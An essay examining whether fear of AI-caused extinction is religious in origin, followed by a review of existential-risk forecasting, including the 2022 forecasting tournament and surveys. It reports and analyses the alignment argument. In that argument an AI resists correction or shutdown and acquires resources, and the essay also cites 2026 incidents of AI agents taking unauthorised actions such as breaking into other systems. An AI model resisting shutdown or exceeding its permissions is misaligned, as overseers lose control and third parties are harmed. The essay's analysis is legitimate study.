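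## AI doom and the claim that it is a religion

Programmers could demonstrate the Y2K fault by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody can run a similar test to show that artificial intelligence could kill everyone, because the systems people fear do not exist yet. Critics often explain the fear as a religion in disguise. The scholars who developed this explanation mostly studied people who expected AI to bring paradise, and it fits those people much better than it fits people who expect extinction.

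### The argument and the people who make it

AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task, including AI research itself. Developers train these systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system could behave well in training while pursuing a goal they never intended. Researchers call the problem of giving AI systems the right goals "alignment", and nobody has solved it for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Whatever goal a superintelligence had, it could usually achieve more by staying switched on and gaining resources, so it would have a reason to resist correction. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that people can switch off an ordinary faulty program until they have fixed it, but a misaligned AI might kill everyone to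 avoid being switched off.

A sceptic can reject this argument at several points. Progress may stop well short of superintelligence, engineers may learn to set goals reliably, or a system with a bad goal may be too weak to defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

Some of the people building AI accept the argument. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote in a statement, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan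 for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

Coxon and Hubinger fear what may happen once AI systems start improving themselves, not today's systems. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. In August, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from its own models as low, but said it was less confident of this than before.

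Other public statements vary widely. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Gilman also agrees with a critic who suspected that Hubinger had made up his number, and Hubinger's post did not include a calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, everyone will die. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which he said that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty.

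### A new world and new bodies

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the most influential comparison between AI and the apocalypse. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) studied popular science books by robotics and AI researchers, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a living brain layer by layer and copies it into a computer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with their machines after a moment he called the Singularity. Geraci's 2010 book on the subject, which Lagerkvist and colleagues summarise, lists four features of apocalyptic belief.

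| Feature | Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses | The AI books |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good and evil are at war, and heaven stands apart from earth | The mind and the machine are good, and the biological body holds them back |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer because evil reigns | People are frustrated by ageing, forgetting and dying |
| A new world | God creates a new heaven and a new earth | Intelligent machines and former humans inhabit a virtual world |
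| Purified bodies | The dead rise in perfected bodies | People copy their minds into machines, think better and become immortal |

This likeness is more specific than those scholars usually find between technology and the Bible, since a new body in a new world is an unusual thing to expect. But Moravec could have reached his conclusion without religion. Nearly everyone dislikes ageing and death, and someone who thinks a mind is a pattern of information may well conclude that a computer could run it.

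The anthropologist Beth Singler, who studied living believers as well as books, attended a two-day conference in Britain on transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. A speaker told the audience, mostly young male students, that they had an urgent duty to help end all suffering. Others discussed a future in which people, perhaps no longer recognisably human, would leave the earth. When Singler suggested that the organisers' search for the ultimate basis of morality sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

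Singler also studied LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member known as Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. It might torment simulated copies of them, even long after they had died. Yudkowsky banned the topic, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members compared the idea to the hell they had heard about in Sunday school and to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if he exists and they don't believe.

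Singler calls the conference an example of existential hope and the forum an example of existential despair. In both, she finds people criticising the present, predicting the future and calling for action, as the biblical prophets did. She chose two vivid cases, so they cannot show how common these attitudes are. Roko's idea, which requires a machine that cares very much about who helped it, closely resembles hell. Coxon and Hubinger accept a different argument, and fear a machine that does not care about people at all.

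### Does a story of salvation fit a fear of extinction?

The prediction that AI will kill everyone includes neither a new world nor new bodies, which are two of Geraci's four features. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from his later book, Geraci writes that apocalyptic believers are "fundamentally optimistic". He says Hollywood disaster films are not really apocalyptic because they show the end of the old world without the beginning of a better one. By his definition, Yudkowsky's prediction is not apocalyptic either.

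Extinction and salvation are harder to separate for people who want machines to replace us. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes an early website on which the "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, declared that they had "no affinity for biological humans". The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the race to build AI would eliminate our species. Brennan replies that a copy with the same memories and personality would be the same person, so a future full of such copies would not mean that everyone had died. Torres and Brennan disagree partly about what counts as survival, and measuring AI systems cannot settle that question.

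Lagerkvist and colleagues recognise that Geraci's description is out of date, because optimists such as Kurzweil have become exceptions and many recent statements about AI are gloomy. They therefore compare AI's public figures with the Hebrew prophets. They argue that these figures repeat a biblical pattern without knowing it, and call this "prophetic memory". For example, they compare the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI could extinguish "the light of consciousness" to Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. The comparison with prophets fits the warnings better than Geraci's does, because a prophet who predicted disaster often hoped that people would change course and avoid it. Coxon hopes for this too, and suggests a temporary ban on improving AI models.

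But their method makes the pattern too easy to find. They searched for texts that combined AI with words like "apocalypse" and "end times", then chose those that best displayed the rhetoric they wanted to study. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says "we'll see in the coming years", they hear an echo of the Hebrew words for a seer, although he was predicting a serious competitor to Google's search engine. They admit the phrase may sound commonplace, but argue that it matters who says it. When Harari denies being a prophet, they note that the prophet Amos denied it too. It is hard to see what could count against the theory if denials also count as evidence for it.

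Gilman argues that it makes no difference whether people expect abundance or extinction, because in both cases a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver the last judgement. He takes this idea from Eric Voegelin's account of movements that tried to bring about the end of history themselves. The description may fit an executive who believes that only his company can guide humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence, but it does not fit Coxon, who resigned because he thought a private company should not be attempting this.

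In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help bring it about. He later decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless somebody first solved alignment. Many people who share his fear still expect enormous benefits if somebody does solve it. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that it seemed "kind of silly" to expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with nothing in between. Those two outcomes do resemble heaven and hell, but people who believe in superintelligence have a non-religious reason to expect extreme results, since anything powerful enough to cure every disease could also do enormous harm. Kelly's objection is stronger against their assumption that AI will become that powerful.

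### TESCREAL: one creed or several?

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru invented the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies that they believe drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match humans at almost any intellectual task.

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- Extropianism and cosmism add the hope of spreading new kinds of minds through space.
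- Singularitarianism is the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good.
- Longtermism is the view that the long-term future is one of the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas motivating much of the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that its racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive among those who want to build AGI. They accuse the AGI movement of using words like "safety" to avoid accountability, and want researchers to build systems for defined tasks that they can test. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an introduction to a forum of religion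 scholars, takes up another of their objections, which does not depend on whether AI engineers are religious. If engineers succeed in aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley, they may do harm because those values are the wrong ones.

Torres also calls TESCREAL a secular religion. They say it promises immortality, a paradise without suffering, and a kind of resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. They compare the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Christ to take believers up to heaven, and the AI apocalypse to the last judgement. They describe the quarrel between people who want to stop AI and those who want to speed it up as a family dispute, or a "clash of eschatologies". Torres became a transhumanist after leaving the evangelical faith of their childhood, and says transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole".

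Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will help determine how it turns out. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on almost everything that matters in politics. TESCREAL is a useful name for such shared assumptions. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief holds them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to be immortal or settle other planets.

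The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and criticizes it for leaving out other strands in the history of AI. Brennan says Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts, such as whether AI could cause extinction within thirty years. People who think it could will worry about AI, while others will worry more about climate change. Torres might reply, probably correctly, that ideology affects which facts people find convincing. But Torres also believes that trying to build the TESCREAL utopia will lead to human extinction, so if predicting extinction were enough to show that someone belonged to a religion, Torres would belong to one too.

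A possible answer comes from another of Torres's works, *Human Extinction*, which argues that Christianity had made permanent human extinction almost unthinkable. The two positions are compatible if the hopes about AI come from religion and the fear of extinction does not.

### What people borrowed, and what they gain

There are three kinds of evidence for a religious origin, and the most direct is documented borrowing from religion. Aleteia's *Why the ideology of AI looks so much like religion* (2026) describes Way of the Future, a now-dissolved church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered in California in 2017 to develop and worship a superintelligence. In an interview for Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026), Will Manidis, a Christian entrepreneur who believes that innovation is a moral imperative, complains that the technology industry lacks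 a good "apologetic", the theological term for a reasoned defence of the faith. According to the National Catholic Reporter, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist.

Two of these three examples are about hope. Thiel's is an explicitly Christian fear, but it is a fear of the Antichrist, a ruler who needs living people to deceive, so it differs from a fear of human extinction. Ben Jones's rule for claiming influence requires an explicit link. Lagerkvist and colleagues say that none of their AI prophets explicitly links himself to the biblical tradition, so their case fails that rule.

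Without documented borrowing from religion, critics have to rely on resemblance. Aleteia, a Catholic publication, uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of the modern self to argue that people who abandon religion keep its longings and inevitably look for new ways to satisfy them. It concludes that the Singularity and mind uploading "are religion", rather than merely resembling it. This goes too far, because a desire to live for ever may explain why somebody hopes that uploading will work, but whether it would work depends on how brains and computers operate. The desire also gives people no obvious reason to predict that AI will kill them.

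AI researchers often reply that they are not religious. The Free Press' *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* finds that AI workers tend to be less religious than other Americans, and that they joke about "building God" without meaning it literally. This only partly answers the claim, because people can absorb a way of thinking in childhood and keep it after they give up the beliefs. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without religion. Christianity Today quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wondering whether much of the enthusiasm for AGI comes from "misplaced religious impulses", though he, like Geraci, was talking about enthusiasm rather than predictions of doom.

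The third kind of evidence is that the belief gives the people who hold it a community, jobs and money. Brennan describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. According to Religion News Service, backers from the effective altruism movement helped fund Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. Singler compares effective altruism's pledge to give away at least 10% of one's income to a church tithe.

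Companies may also benefit from the fear. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that predicting destruction by superintelligence serves the same interests as promising that it will solve everything, because both make the technology seem immensely powerful. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the September warnings could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Marketing could explain why an executive talks about extinction, but it explains Coxon's statement less well, because he resigned, accused both companies of irresponsibility and proposed measures that would prevent them from improving their products.

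Belief in AI doom may also have led to violence. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. The suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist", and his family says he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed the "apocalypse cult" of people who predict AI doom, but most AI safety advocates condemned the attack. How a desperate listener might react is a good reason for people who predict extinction to speak carefully, but it does not make their prediction less likely to be true.

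### India as a test

Geraci's book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* compares India with the United States, a comparison that can test the religious explanation. He traces the American hope of salvation through AI to Christian theology, Cold War anxieties and science fiction. If he is right, engineers in India, a mostly Hindu country, should find this hope less natural than American engineers do. Indian engineers might also imagine a different kind of ending, because Hindu traditions describe immense cycles of decline and renewal.

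A difference in beliefs between engineers in the two countries would be only weak evidence for this explanation. Several of the companies closest to building superintelligence are in California, so engineers there hear far more about the alignment problem than most engineers in Bangalore do, whatever their religion. Finding the same beliefs in both places would not refute Geraci either, because Indian engineers know American ideas well.

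Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing colleagues from different religious backgrounds in one laboratory, but they would need to ask about mind uploading and extinction separately. If upbringing predicted hopes of immortality but not estimates of extinction risk, Geraci would be right about those hopes, and critics would be wrong to extend his theory to the fear of extinction.

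### Applying the charge to everyone else

Anyone who dismisses fears about AI because they resemble religion should apply the same test to other views. Elon Musk predicts that money will not matter in 2036. Kahn, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, compares him to a preacher who announces the millennium and then asks for donations, since Musk sells the technologies that are supposed to make money unnecessary. The effective accelerationists promise to preserve "the light of technocapital", which sounds at least as religious as anything Coxon wrote. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the two camps to rival denominations that both want to convert everyone.

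Confident dismissal can also depend on a view about religion. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, has said that talk of AGI is about creating God and that, as a firm atheist, he does not believe in AGI. But a computer that outperforms people at every intellectual task would not have to be supernatural. Mensch may be right that nobody will build one soon, but his atheism is not a reason to think so.

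In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), the religion scholar Liz Bucar defines "eschatology" as a person's beliefs about where things are heading and what they should therefore do now. Her examples are a socialist who wants to build a future with free childcare and an official who wants to restore the past by closing the border. It is useful to ask technology leaders what future they expect, because their expectations affect what they build. But this definition covers everyone, so having an eschatology cannot show that a particular prediction is irrational.

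### Evidence that does not depend on religion

The argument for AI risk includes claims that researchers can investigate without knowing anyone's beliefs. They can measure how well AI systems perform difficult tasks, and the systems have improved rapidly. They can test whether a trained system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They can also study what happens when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, get access to real computers. In 2026 companies disclosed that their agents had taken serious unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' systems.

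The incidents confirm one part of the argument, that an AI system can do harmful things its developers never asked for. William Miller and Dorothy Martin had no comparable evidence for their predictions. Miller could not observe part of the Second Coming in advance, and Martin had no earlier, smaller saucer landing to point to.

The evidence from current AI models does not show that a future system will have lasting goals of its own or could defeat everyone trying to stop it. Coxon says the worst current models can do is hack into systems and perhaps damage infrastructure. An agent may exceed its instructions simply because it pursues a task too persistently. Rising test scores don't show this either, since skill at mathematics or programming may not translate into the ability to take over the world. British officials in the 1930s also had real evidence about bombing but extrapolated badly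 from it.

Kelly offers a general reason to distrust predictions that AI is about to take off, which is that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before the sharp rise. He is right about the appearance. If a quantity doubles every year, each year's increase is twice the last one, so the real change always seems about to start. But that quantity still grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If some level of ability would be dangerous, exponential growth could still reach it. Whether it does depends on where that level lies and how long the doubling continues, and neither Kelly's argument nor the comparison with religion helps to answer those questions.

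## Putting numbers on catastrophe: the 2022 tournament and what followed

Evan Hubinger gave no calculation for his estimate of the risk from AI, so readers could only decide whether to trust his judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to produce better numbers. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others forecasters with excellent records, and offered them money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. The two groups' final forecasts were far apart, and later events have provided little evidence about which group is right about extinction.

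### How people arrive at a number

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They informally rated each method on criteria including rigour (how well it uses the available evidence) and how well it deals with uncertainty.

| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty |
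|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general facts, such as our place in human history | Very low | Very low |
| Simple models | Extrapolate from smaller or earlier events | Low | Low |
| Fault trees | Map the failures that could combine to cause a disaster | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Do the same, but let the causes affect one another | High to medium | High |
| Adapted scientific models | Extend existing models, for example of the climate | High | High |
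| One person's judgement | Ask an expert | Low to medium | Very low |
| Opinion surveys | Combine many people's answers | Medium | Low |
| Weighted judgements | Count some people's answers more than others' | Low to medium | Low |
| Structured discussion | Let experts compare reasons and revise their answers | High to medium | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people bet on the outcome | Medium | Low |

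The two methods with the best ratings need a detailed model of the system. Without one, a careful calculation can be less informative than it looks. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. In this model, a pandemic can start only if a worker catches the virus and the laboratory then fails to contain it. Their estimate differed from Fouchier's by a factor of more than ten million.

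Every AI estimate in the review relied at least partly on opinion, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes or tested model of how one would happen. Beard and colleagues therefore wanted more structured ways of collecting opinions about AI. One example is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. Anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The technique spreads knowledge around the group, but some experts may move towards the others' answers only to avoid standing out.

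### Surveys of people and of language models

Most estimates of AI risk have come from surveys. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high probabilities. The question had no deadline, so one researcher may have been thinking about 2040 and another about 2400.

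In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an early 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated this as the most recent large survey of experts. The survey's answers predate several years of rapid progress in AI.

Survey results also depend on who answers and when. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the talk and the discussion that followed. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

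These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. The change was concentrated among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. A good argument can justify changing one's mind, but an estimate that moves this far in about an hour is not a stable measurement.

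In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, typically about 13% at the expensive end compared with 7% at the cheap end.

The models' agreement is poor evidence about the risk itself, because they learn from much of the same text. That text probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. The estimates would be stronger evidence if models still gave them after developers had removed published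 estimates from the training data, or if each model's estimate varied with its measured abilities. Nobody has yet run either test, so the study mainly documents what chatbots tell people who ask about the danger.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament's organisers wanted participants with a record of accurate forecasts. Philip Tetlock had found such people through his Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. IARPA's questions covered events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It outperformed the average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

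The most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. Beard and colleagues report that training in probability, teamwork and keeping score all improved forecasts, and that even an hour of training helped noticeably. However, superforecasters did considerably worse on questions about events more than a year ahead. Tetlock (2022) argues in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes too slowly and good short-run indicators of the long-run outcome are hard to find.

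The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made individual forecasts and worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

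The tournament's organizers could score forecasts about the near future against what happened. For questions about dates after 2030, they used a method called reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and scores higher for predicting it well. Suppose twenty people separately estimate the height of a tower, and each earns money for guessing the group's median. If they know nothing about one another, each does best by estimating the height carefully, because the others will be doing the same.

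Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. But the method works less well when people already know one another's views, because a participant who has heard that AI researchers are worried can predict their answers without thinking about AI.

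### What the forecasters expected by 2100

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The superforecasters' medians were:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
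| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause. AI experts put the chances from AI alone at 12% and 3%. The experts' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' median.

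The superforecasters' medians for extinction from separate causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half their 1% median for extinction from any cause. They may have included other dangers in the total. Group medians also need not add up, because the median forecaster on AI may not be the median forecaster on the total.

A survey of the public found a more serious problem with small probabilities. People's estimates of the risk of extinction were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the wording. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between the two groups.

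Disagreement about whether advanced AI would arrive explained only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

### Why the debate changed few minds

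Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as probability theory requires, but easier to understand if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when no result is likely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This could explain why the believers kept their views, but it is less clear that it explains why the sceptics did too.

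The format also made persuasion difficult. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled that his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Since that movement takes existential risk unusually seriously, the experts' higher risk estimates may partly reflect who chose to take part.

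People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of machine learning can't explain a higher estimate for nuclear war. A general belief about how fragile society is could affect all three estimates, as it affected British expectations of bombing in the 1930s.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top group had only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may be because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

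The superforecasters' estimates were low, but when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups still gave AI the largest share.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

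The worried group and the sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

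The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from about 0.1% to 1%.

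The participants expected the answer to this question to close only about 5% of the gap, reducing it from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics would learn a lot from a positive answer, but they hardly expected one. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are the kind of practical evidence the sceptics asked for, although breaking into a computer system is much easier than surviving every attempt to shut the agent down.

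Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They also roughly agreed on the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Because this covers more than extinction, their agreement is looser than it seems. They disagreed much more about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

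The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, which would make a sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group compared AI to the arrival of humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction. Neither group could show that its reference class was the right one. Even so, some sceptics considered the danger serious. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

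### The first 38 answers

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
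|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts had also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters had, which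 made them more accurate on that subject.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, helped these rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

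The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. They found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about extinction, so the results give no reason to dismiss either the more worried or the less worried as bad at forecasting.

The errors about AI still matter because, in the follow-up survey, the superforecasters said that the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2070 would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction. If faster progress makes that arrival more likely, they should now be at least somewhat more worried than they were in 2022. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

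### How little a quiet outcome reveals

Suppose that 3% and 0.38%, the two medians for extinction through AI, were rival estimates for an event that somebody could safely observe. If it does not happen, the lower estimate had given that result a probability of 99.62% and the higher one 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one estimate over the other, is

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03

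An observer who began undecided between the two estimates should now be only 50.7% confident in the lower one.

If she had 100 independent questions like this and none of the events happened, the ratios would multiply to about 14 to 1, and she should be about 93% confident in the lower estimates. A single event would cut the combined ratio to less than 2 to 1, because it would favour the higher estimate by about 8 to 1.

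Extinction forecasts can't be tested over a hundred independent trials. For extinction through AI by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, so if humanity survives until then, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.0002. The mathematics olympiad result was much more informative, favouring the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, which makes it about as strong as 50 of the quiet questions above. But it is evidence about how fast AI improves, which is only one part of the argument about extinction.

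In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue similarly against relying on forecasters' records. They imagine two people forecasting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score, because the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

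This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a forecaster says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and researchers test her only on rare events. After about 265 independent questions with no event, the evidence would favour the lower figure by 14 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor object more convincingly that skill at judging other rare events may not carry over to AI.

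### Should governments use the numbers?

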